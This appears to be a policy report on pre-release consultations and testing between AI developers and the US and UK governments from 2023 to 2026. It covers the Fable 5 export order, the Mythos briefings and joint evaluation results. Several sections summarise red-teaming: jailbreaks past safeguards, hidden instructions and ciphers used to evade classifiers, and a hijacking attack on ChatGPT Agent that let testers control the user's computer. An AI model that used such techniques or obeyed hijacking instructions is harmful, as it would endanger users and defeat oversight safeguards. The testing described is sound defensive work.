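# Consultations between AI companies and governments before a model is released: their record and accountability

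## What a consultation before release is, and how to tell whether it bound anyone

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released the model three days earlier and complied by taking it offline for everyone. US officials had helped test the model before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes weeks of work with the US government and others to probe the model's safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that should stop it from helping with harmful tasks. Taking part in that work did not keep the government from restricting access after the release, which raises the question of what a consultation commits either side to.

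A pre-release consultation is a briefing, demonstration or test in which a developer shows officials a model before it is generally available. These consultations cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. In 2026 they have mainly been about hacking, because these models can find flaws in software, which helps both people who want to repair the flaws and people who want to exploit them.

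Formally, developers take part by choice. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides for a voluntary review and states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. British testing is also voluntary, although the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

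### The forms a consultation takes

In a briefing, the lightest form of consultation, company staff describe a model to officials, who learn what the company chooses to tell them. Officials can ask questions but cannot check the answers. Sometimes officials convene the conversation themselves. Axios reported in *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* that a White House office led calls in the spring of 2026 with technology and cybersecurity leaders about Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws.

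In a demonstration, officials watch the model perform a task. This shows them that it can do the task at least once with the prompts and tools used, but not how often it fails or what else it can do. Demonstrations are better at exposing weaknesses than at establishing strengths. One working jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) proves that the safeguards can fail, but the model could refuse every harmful request in a demonstration without proving that they hold.

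When officials test the model itself, they set their own tasks and score the results. They often want a version that the public will never see, with safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and the officials are testing for ability. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026), the US standards institute NIST reported that developers frequently supply such versions. Even so, the results establish only a minimum for the model's abilities. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which the UK government published when it founded its own testing body, warns that evaluations may not find the limits of a model's capabilities, and lists evaluators' tendency to underestimate systems as a research problem.

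Testing the safeguards, by contrast, requires every protection to be in place. The British paper describes methods ranging from automated or hand-crafted attacks on a whole system to close examination of single components. Officials learn how much effort it takes to defeat the protections and what an attacker gains by doing so.

The Fable 5 case shows how little such a result can rule out. Anthropic said that government, private and internal testers together spent thousands of hours on the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The company added that narrower jailbreaks exist for every safeguard in the industry, and it understood the government's order to rest on one of these. If that is right, the order did not contradict the test results, because safeguards can withstand attempts at a universal jailbreak and still let a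 narrow one through.

A standing agreement sets terms for repeated testing. The NIST announcement concerned agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover evaluation before and after release, joint research and work in classified settings. By then the American testing center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Repeated testing should let officials compare a developer's successive models, and rival developers' models, on similar tasks. NIST described the results as "voluntary product improvements". By that description, the developer decides whether to fix a problem that testing finds.

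### Which agencies take part, and which can compel

Six public bodies recur in the record.

- CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing center, evaluates models and acts as industry's main point of contact in the US government. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and now has the name that heads NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It cannot compel a developer to do anything.
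- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models for the British government. Its founding paper states that it is "not a regulator" and bears no responsibility for release decisions.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House and stood at the center of pre-release review in 2026. The June order gives it a consulting role and no power over developers.
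- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals intelligence agency. Under the June order its director decides, using a classified benchmark, which systems count as "covered frontier models", the ones for which the voluntary review exists. That designation does not oblige a developer to submit a model or hold it back.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian government networks and helps operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. It issues binding directives, but those directives bind federal agencies and not AI companies.
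- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, decides which exports need a license. It can impose that requirement on a single company through a private notice known as an "is-informed" letter, which is the form that the Fable 5 order took, according to Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*.

Of these six, only BIS has used a power that can take a model off the market. It first did so in June 2026, with an order that the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, called the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The government has other powers it could use. The Defense Production Act lets a president direct private industry for national defense, and the Biden administration used it to demand disclosures from AI companies. Trump had not invoked it as of July 2026, according to Axios' *Inside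 the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

This arrangement puts technical knowledge and legal power in different offices. CAISI tests models but cannot stop a release, while BIS can stop one but has no role of its own in the review. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the June order gives the Commerce Department only a consultative role in designing the classified tests, and that the department's export office acted against Fable 5 before those tests could have existed. BIS can therefore act against a model even if its developer has satisfied every tester.

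The testers' own standing is also unsettled. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Reuters relayed in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) that in October the administration was planning to have three senior CAISI officials report to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. CISA did not get access to Mythos when other agencies first did, and an industry source described it to Axios as "at the table, not in the game". UK AISI has more money and staff than CAISI but depends just as much on companies' goodwill. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) passed on reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would give UK AISI access to their newest systems.

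### Four questions to ask of each case

To tell whether a consultation bound anyone, one can ask:

1. Did the developer change the model or its safeguards?
2. Did the developer delay the release, or narrow it to fewer users?
3. Did officials use a legal power, or credibly threaten to use one?
4. Could someone outside the company and the government verify the answers?

A change counts only if the consultation caused it, and timing alone is poor evidence of that. Developers adjust their models up to the day of launch, and their own staff look for the same faults as the government's testers. The best evidence would be an account of a specific finding, the fix that followed, and a second test. Something close to this exists for Fable 5, but it covers the weeks after the shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that the company trained against the reported jailbreak,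 and says CAISI researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change. An order prompted that fix, however, and Anthropic's two statements identify no comparable finding from the consultation before launch.

Delayed or narrowed releases raise a similar problem. Developers often give a model to "trusted partners", organizations that may use it before the general public, and they may do this for their own reasons. To tell whether a consultation changed a release, readers need to know the date and audience the developer had planned before it spoke to officials, and companies seldom publish these plans.

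The question about legal power separates binding actions from requests. A binding action is one that a law, order, license or enforceable contract requires a party to take. A request is something officials ask for without invoking any legal power, whether or not the developer feels free to refuse. A threat falls between the two, because an official asks for something and also signals that a refusal will lead to the use of a legal power. The law treats threats differently from requests.

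One of the main disputes about the American system is whether later consultations took place under threat. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the Fable 5 order implicitly threatens every future frontier model. It regards OpenAI's agreement to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model that summer as voluntary in name only. According to Axios, the White House's position was that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release a model. The think tank's case seems strong on incentives, because BIS had just shown that it could and would act, and the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February after a quarrel over contract terms. Its evidence is weaker, because the think tank infers what OpenAI's managers were thinking from what had happened to a competitor. A credible threat requires an official with a usable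 power and some sign, in words or conduct, that refusal would trigger it.

A consultation could also bind the government, for example by committing it to finish its tests by a certain date or to raise its objections before launch instead of after. Anthropic had no such protection in June. The executive order signed ten days before the shutdown sets a window of up to 30 days for government access, but it states that it creates no right enforceable against the United States.

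To verify a claim, an outsider (here, a journalist, researcher, member of Congress or judge) needs a document, a published result or the chance to repeat the test. A company's word is not enough, and neither is an agency's agreement with the company if both rely on the same unpublished tests. The classified benchmark is the clearest example of this problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside body to catch errors.

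### Useful, binding and legitimating

A consultation can be useful without binding anyone. If testers find a flaw and the developer fixes it because it does not want to ship a faulty product, the public is safer even though no law required the fix. Officials who learn what a model can do a few weeks before its release can also use that time to patch government systems and alert banks or utilities. The British government had this in mind when it described its institute's evaluations as an early warning system. But a voluntary arrangement cannot settle a disagreement, because the developer decides which findings to act on.

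By contrast, the Fable 5 order bound Anthropic completely and at once, but by Anthropic's account the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so nobody outside could judge whether the concern justified the remedy. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) criticized that summer's decisions as deal-by-deal reactions without a clear standard or public explanation. Even before the order, *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) had warned that without settled rules the government would get its access through back channels, on terms that shift from case to case. It described this, in the words of former White House adviser Dean Ball, as "opaque and essentially lawless".

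Government oversight can be both binding and open. The ABC News report contrasts AI testing with the work of the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. While complying with the order, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process.

Consultations also have a legitimacy effect, meaning that a developer or an agency gains public standing from having consulted, whether or not anything changed. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic defended its safeguards by citing testing by the US government and UK AISI. When the model returned, the company reported that CAISI researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Agencies benefit too. The AI Security Institute, for example, lists early access to leading models among its credentials.

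None of this is necessarily misleading. If the tests were serious, users have some reason to trust the product more. But a company gains credibility by taking part, whether the test was cursory or thorough, and that credibility tends to exceed what the testers meant to give. UK AISI does not aim to declare any system safe, and techUK (2024), a British industry association, told its members not to treat the institute's evaluations as approval.

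### Limits of the evidence

Most of what is publicly known about these consultations comes from the companies and agencies involved. Anthropic is the main source on how officials tested Fable 5, and NIST on how many evaluations CAISI has completed. Much of the press coverage relies on unnamed officials. Each party has an interest in what it reports. A developer gains from reporting praise and has little reason to describe an embarrassing flaw that a tester caught. An agency wants to appear influential, but it also needs the developer to return with the next model, which may make it slow to criticize.

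Independent sources confirm some facts. Greenberg Traurig noted that a US official confirmed the Fable 5 directive, and *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported it within hours. There is no serious doubt that the order existed, but the government's reasons for it are much less certain because the letter was private.

Governments have published less as the consultations have become more frequent. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 members of Congress asked why. The White House completed its voluntary testing framework that month but had not released it by September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). UK AISI publishes selected results but keeps the details of its methods confidential so that developers cannot prepare for the tests.

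The hardest problem is that outsiders can't distinguish an undisclosed change from no change. If a tester finds a serious flaw, the developer fixes it, and neither mentions it, the public record will be the same as if officials had found nothing or had been ignored. The same problem applies to the unreleased models among CAISI's 40-odd evaluations, since a developer may have shelved one because of a test result or because it was too expensive to run. When nothing has been disclosed, outsiders can conclude only that there is no public evidence of a change.

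## Promises and first access agreements, 2023 to 2024

Government access to unreleased models began with a speech in June 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak told London Tech Week that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the British government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was unclear what the companies had agreed to share. "Early" might mean before the public or only before other researchers, and "priority" access need not come before a release at all. By the end of 2024, governments and companies had written longer documents on access, and officials had tested unreleased models and published two sets of results.

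### The White House commitments of July 2023

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Two of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) relate to consultation. The companies "commit to internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" in areas that include biological and cyber risks. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. The companies also promise to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

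Neither promise gives any government the right to see a model, so a company could keep these promises and still release a model that no official had seen. A company could choose its own external red-teamers, and the only outsiders the text mentions for this work are "independent domain experts". The companies would "engage closely with governments", but only "as appropriate", and the text does not specify who decides what is appropriate. It also sets no date for sharing anything and no consequence if a red team finds something alarming.

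The commitments were also narrow in scope. Where they mention particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. They do not specify how to measure a model's power. The developer of a new model that was much better at hacking but otherwise ordinary could argue that the commitments did not cover it.

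Companies promised to publish reports on significant new models within this scope, although they could omit evaluations of dangerous capabilities that they thought it irresponsible to disclose. The Associated Press story *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (PBS, 2023) noted that the commitments do not specify who will audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The administration itself described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

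### The one legal duty: Executive Order 14110

On October 30, 2023, President Biden issued *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). The order relied on the Defense Production Act and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by automating cyberattacks. The definition included models whose developers had added safeguards against such uses.

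Until the department wrote its own technical definition, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion basic calculations), or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running at its theoretical maximum would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

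Developers above the threshold had to tell the government about:

- current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, and any steps taken to improve safety.

This requirement obliged developers to report, but not to submit to testing. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, they had to hand over the results of any tests they had already run for a list of dangers, so a company that had not tested for one of them had nothing to report on it. The reporting provisions gave officials no right to use the model and no power to delay its release, and did not provide for publication of the reports. Officials could learn a good deal from the reports, but would have needed some other power to act on them.

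The duty ended on January 20, 2025, when President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order are similar to those in Biden's, but the newer order relies on voluntary participation.

### Bletchley and the founding of the institutes

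Three days after Biden signed the order, ten countries, the European Union and most of the leading AI companies met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss safety testing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI attended. The meeting produced a weakly worded chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Participants "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together to test the next generation of models. Governments acknowledged an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". Tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed", but the statement does not specify who should conduct them.

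No company promised in the statement to hand over a model. The statement also tied each government's role to models "developed within their countries", which for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta meant the United States. Britain could cite a reservation about governments protecting their citizens wherever a model is deployed, but this gave it no right of access.

British ministers described the outcome much more strongly. A week later one of them told the House of Commons that the summit had secured "an agreement on Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models", according to the debate record in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, spoke of a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing" in evidence published by the UK Parliament. She was answering a question about whether the government would bring in an AI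 bill that session, and the answer was no. This is an early case of the legitimacy effect, because a minister who was asked about the absence of a law cited a consultation that had barely started.

The British and US governments both built the capacity to test models. Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, whose first milestone was to be ready for the models due in 2024. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which later became CAISI, followed from Biden's order and launched within NIST in February 2024.

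### The dispute over British access

In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with the British institute before releasing them. Only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had done so. Anthropic had launched Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it first. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

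Clark's reply explained the lack of access without disputing it. The companies had not breached the Bletchley statement, because its text contained no promise from them about access. They had fallen short of what ministers told Parliament. They may also have fallen short of what Sunak announced in June 2023, but outsiders could not tell without the terms of that earlier arrangement.

Britain's AI Security Institute, as it is now called, later wrote that it had "conducted several pre-deployment tests". That phrase doesn't identify the models or the companies. The statement is consistent with Politico's account if the tests involved Google DeepMind's models or took place after April.

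In May, a House of Commons committee said it was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute could not get access to unreleased models, and warned that this would undermine the institute's mission if true, Computer Weekly reported. The committee asked the government which models the institute had tested. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, it also asked whether the institute had requested changes to improve safety, and worried that a body that could not compel access might struggle to get it in future.

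Those are the right questions, and ministers have continued to avoid the first. In October 2025 Narayan, the AI minister, said that more than 30 models had been tested before or after release (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Three months later a member of Parliament asked him whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided the same early access as Google DeepMind. He answered that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

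### The American agreements of August 2024

OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute on August 29, 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum sets up a framework for the institute "to receive access to major new models" before and after their release. The institute and the companies would also jointly study how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

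This was far more specific than anything from 2023, because a named agency would get access to named companies' models before release. But the announcement does not say which models count as "major", how long before a launch access begins, or whether testers get a version without safeguards. It describes the institute's feedback as being about "potential safety improvements" and mentions no obligation to make them.

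The memoranda may cover some of these points, but NIST did not publish them. *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (Nextgov/FCW, 2024) reports that a spokesperson, when asked, cited "commercial sensitivities". *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the documents as not legally binding. If so, the institute could not have sued for access to a model, nor a company for a quick answer. Such memoranda can still contain enforceable clauses, for instance on confidentiality, but only the text would show whether these did.

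OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the agreement and said it was important "that this happens at a national level". Companies had good reasons to prefer this arrangement to a regulator. They got free expert testing and public credit, and they still decided whether to release their models.

### The first joint tests

That autumn, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22, 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on December 5. They gave each developer their findings before the model's release. Both tests covered biology, cyber skills, and software and AI development, and the Sonnet test also covered safeguards.

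Each institute ran its own tasks. Staff first tested the model on a practice set, checked the results for technical problems that were holding it back, adjusted the prompts and tools, and then ran the full set. For comparison, they ran similar tasks on models already on the market. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1. They compared o1 with the same three models and the upgraded Sonnet.

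The main scores come from two NIST summaries, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. "Best baseline" is the highest score among the comparison models.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best baseline | o1 | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
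| US: improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human improvement) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of these gaps are too small to mean much. The hacking tests have few challenges, and a model gets credit for a challenge if it succeeds in at least one of ten attempts. Sonnet trails by one challenge out of 40 on the American set and leads by one out of 14 at the British apprentice level, meaning the skills of someone with one to three years in the profession.

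The technical reports contain further signs of noise. In the Sonnet report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) scored the model at 36% on apprentice-level challenges. In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) scored the same model at 46%, on a set that by then had 13 challenges. The o1 report is also inconsistent about o1's own score on these challenges, giving 46% in the summary but 36%, the figure NIST used, in the results section.

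The clearest advance was on the American hacking set, where o1 solved every challenge that any baseline model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. But its ten-point lead over the best baseline was only slightly larger than the standard error on each score, which was about eight points.

In biology, the US institute found that Sonnet scored well below human experts on most of its laboratory research questions. But when testers gave the model software for analyzing DNA and protein sequences, it slightly outscored the experts on questions about those sequences. The British institute withheld its biology findings for both models. Specialists from two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, were already involved in this work. They read transcripts of o1's hacking attempts and advised on how realistic the challenges were.

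The most worrying result was that jailbreaks often got past Sonnet's safeguards. Most of the publicly available jailbreaks that the US institute tried worked. The British institute added its own and concluded that attackers could "routinely" get past the safeguards it tested. Both noted that other companies' models had the same weakness and that developers may have protections beyond those built into the model. The o1 test had no safeguards section, and neither institute gave a reason. The reason may be that the version they received lacked some of the protections planned for the public release.

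In both technical reports, the institutes warn readers not to take the results as a sign that a model is safe or appropriate for release. They had "a limited period of access" to each model, though they did not say how many days, and they expected users to find abilities and jailbreaks that they had missed. The version of o1 they tested had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers, so testers had to build workarounds, and a better-tuned version might have scored higher. The British institute wrote that it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's abilities in the time it had.

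### Whether the tests changed anything

Neither the institutes nor the developers documented a change to either model that resulted from these tests. The public version of o1 had protections that the tested version lacked, but OpenAI had already planned to add them. If the tests had led to a fix, it would probably have addressed the safeguard findings on Sonnet. Anthropic learned of the institutes' initial findings before the launch, but the institutes' published account does not mention a repair or a second test.

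The developers' own documents add little, though both companies used them to tell customers that government experts had tested the product. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint testing as part of a "continued effort to partner with external experts". OpenAI (2024) used the same phrase in its system card for o1, the safety document it published with the model, and noted that the institutes' evaluations were "not included in this report". The shared wording may mean that the parties had agreed on how to describe the tests.

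There is also no evidence that either company delayed or narrowed its release, although neither published a launch date it had planned before the testing. Officials had little reason to ask for a delay, because both models performed about as well as products already on sale and the jailbreak problem was common to the whole industry. The 2024 tests therefore do not show whether a developer would hold back a model at an agency's request.

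The only legal power in use was the Commerce Department's power to require reports from developers under Executive Order 14110. The department also housed the US institute, so a developer negotiating voluntary access in August 2024 was negotiating with the same department that could demand its test results. NIST described the evaluations as building on the order, but no official is on record as threatening to use the Defense Production Act against a company that refused to sign.

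Outsiders could check more of this than of most later consultations. The technical reports detailed the methods, sample tasks and error margins. The American hacking and biology questions came from public collections, so any researcher could run them on the released models and see whether the scores were plausible. The British scores are harder to reproduce because the institute kept 32 of its 47 hacking challenges private. Outsiders could not examine the versions the institutes tested or read the feedback they gave the developers. The institutes also published their findings on Sonnet four weeks after its release and those on o1 thirteen days after, which limited the public's use of the results.

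## Testing by security agencies and the Mythos briefings, 2025 to May 2026

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the center CAISI on June 3, 2025, and turned its mission toward national security and American competitiveness. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that they would no longer limit innovators. The center would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, but it would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would also look for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

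The tests changed less than the language did, since the 2024 evaluations had already concentrated on hacking and biology. But CAISI now had orders to help American AI companies as well as examine them, which gave it a reason not to embarrass them. It also had less leverage, because Trump had ended the Biden-era reporting duty in January and CAISI learned about a model only what the developer agreed to share. Even so, the best-documented cases in which government testing changed a product come from that year.

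### Flaws that testers found and companies fixed

OpenAI and Anthropic both described such cases on September 12, 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reported that CAISI staff had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. The testers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which tricks an AI agent into following an outsider's instructions. The combination worked about half the time. It let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

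The link between finding and fix is unusually clear here, but this wasn't quite a pre-release consultation. CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, but attacked it only after OpenAI had released it, so customers were using a vulnerable product until the fix.

The British work with OpenAI started earlier in the products' development. In May 2025 UK AISI began attacking the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons. These included the safeguards for ChatGPT Agent, released in July, and GPT-5, released in August. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. The testers could also read the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check for forbidden requests. The two teams met about once a week. The institute would attack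 a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the institute would attack again.

The testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or by retraining its classifiers (programs that label text as harmful or harmless). By the end, according to OpenAI, the institute judged that the safeguards were much stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many alarms, which would probably have got an ordinary user banned. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, so some of what they found would have been hard for anyone else to find.

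Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports a similar experience with the company's own classifiers. Both agencies tested several versions, including some before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic patched a weakness after the agencies got past early versions with hidden instructions, and it improved its detection after they disguised harmful requests with ciphers. One universal jailbreak hid harmful exchanges so well that the company restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. This was the largest change that either company attributed to government testers.

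Anthropic wrote that the agencies found flaws before and after release, but it did not date the findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the redesign came before or after a launch. Neither company reported postponing a product because of the tests. OpenAI described the British work as ongoing and not tied to any single launch.

The agencies confirmed the outline of the companies' accounts. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), from CAISI's parent body, NIST, credited the center's research with "concrete security improvements" and referred readers to the companies' blog posts for details. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, did the same and added that both companies had given the institute the access it needed. This confirmation is some evidence for the companies' findings,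 because an agency would probably object if a company invented one. But the agencies supplied no figures of their own, and the companies chose which flaws to describe. The two institutes had published detailed test results in 2024, though no record of a fix, but a year later the public had very little data with which to check the listed fixes.

### A nuclear filter built with the government

In one project, officials helped build a safeguard as well as test it. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment for signs that they could help someone build a nuclear weapon. It then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA drew up the list at a classification level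 that let it share the contents with the company.

Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. The classifier was hard to test because Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations and NNSA had to protect classified information. So Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples that NNSA provided, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA. The agency checked whether the scores matched the intended labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the process.

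In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas such conversations are rare in real use. The classifier was therefore tested on fairly few harmless prompts. If Anthropic used 400 prompts, about 110 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations would still flag none of those 110 about one time in nine.

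The classifier wrongly flagged some discussions of Middle East news when Anthropic ran it on a portion of Claude's traffic. A second system, which reviews groups of flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic gave no error rate for real traffic.

This case is the strongest argument for involving security agencies at all. Much of what distinguishes a dangerous nuclear question from a textbook one is secret, so a private company could not have compiled the list on its own. By contrast, a good outside hacker could have found many of the flaws in ChatGPT Agent or in Anthropic's filters.

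### Why the companies made the changes

No law or order required any of this, and both companies called their work with the agencies voluntary. Neither company reported that officials had threatened consequences if a flaw was not fixed.

The companies had ordinary commercial reasons to act. A flaw that lets a stranger impersonate customers online can ruin a product, and this one took OpenAI a day to fix. As in 2024, they also got expert testing at little cost. OpenAI itself described the legitimacy effect when it listed trust in its systems and wider adoption of AI among the benefits of the work.

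Developers that face a different law in each state also have a political interest in showing that federal testing works. In a post about state and federal legislation, OpenAI argued that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems and that Congress should build a single national regime around a stronger CAISI.

These incentives are strong when a fix is cheap and improves the product. They are weaker when the remedy is to delay a profitable model or keep it from most customers, and none of the 2025 cases involved that choice. In April 2026 Anthropic did keep a model from most customers, after briefing the government about it.

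### Who learned of Mythos Preview, and when

Anthropic employees began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. Tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On April 7 Anthropic announced the model in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and said it had no plans to make it generally available. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use it to find and repair flaws in important software. More than 40 other organizations got access.

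By then Anthropic had briefed senior US officials, according to a company official quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). The official said that this happened "prior to any external release" and that the company's discussions had included CISA and CAISI. Anthropic gave Platformer much the same account, reported in *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Jack Clark, the co-founder who in 2024 had called pre-deployment testing hard to implement, now said that "the government has to know about this stuff", as quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). British officials also received briefings, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*.

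The dates of these briefings are not public. Anthropic wrote on April 7 that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. If "external release" includes that early use, the first briefings took place by about mid-March, before any outside company had the model. If the phrase means only the announcement, officials may have heard about Mythos after private companies had started using it.

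Officials learned about the model's "full capabilities", for attack as well as defense, but the Anthropic official did not say whether they saw it hack anything or only heard a description. Some agencies also tested the model. In its system card, Anthropic listed government organizations among the outside testers and said it had used their results in assessing the risks. These and other outside testers examined areas including hacking, weapons and loss of human control over the model. Anthropic did not describe any change to the model that resulted from the government's tests.

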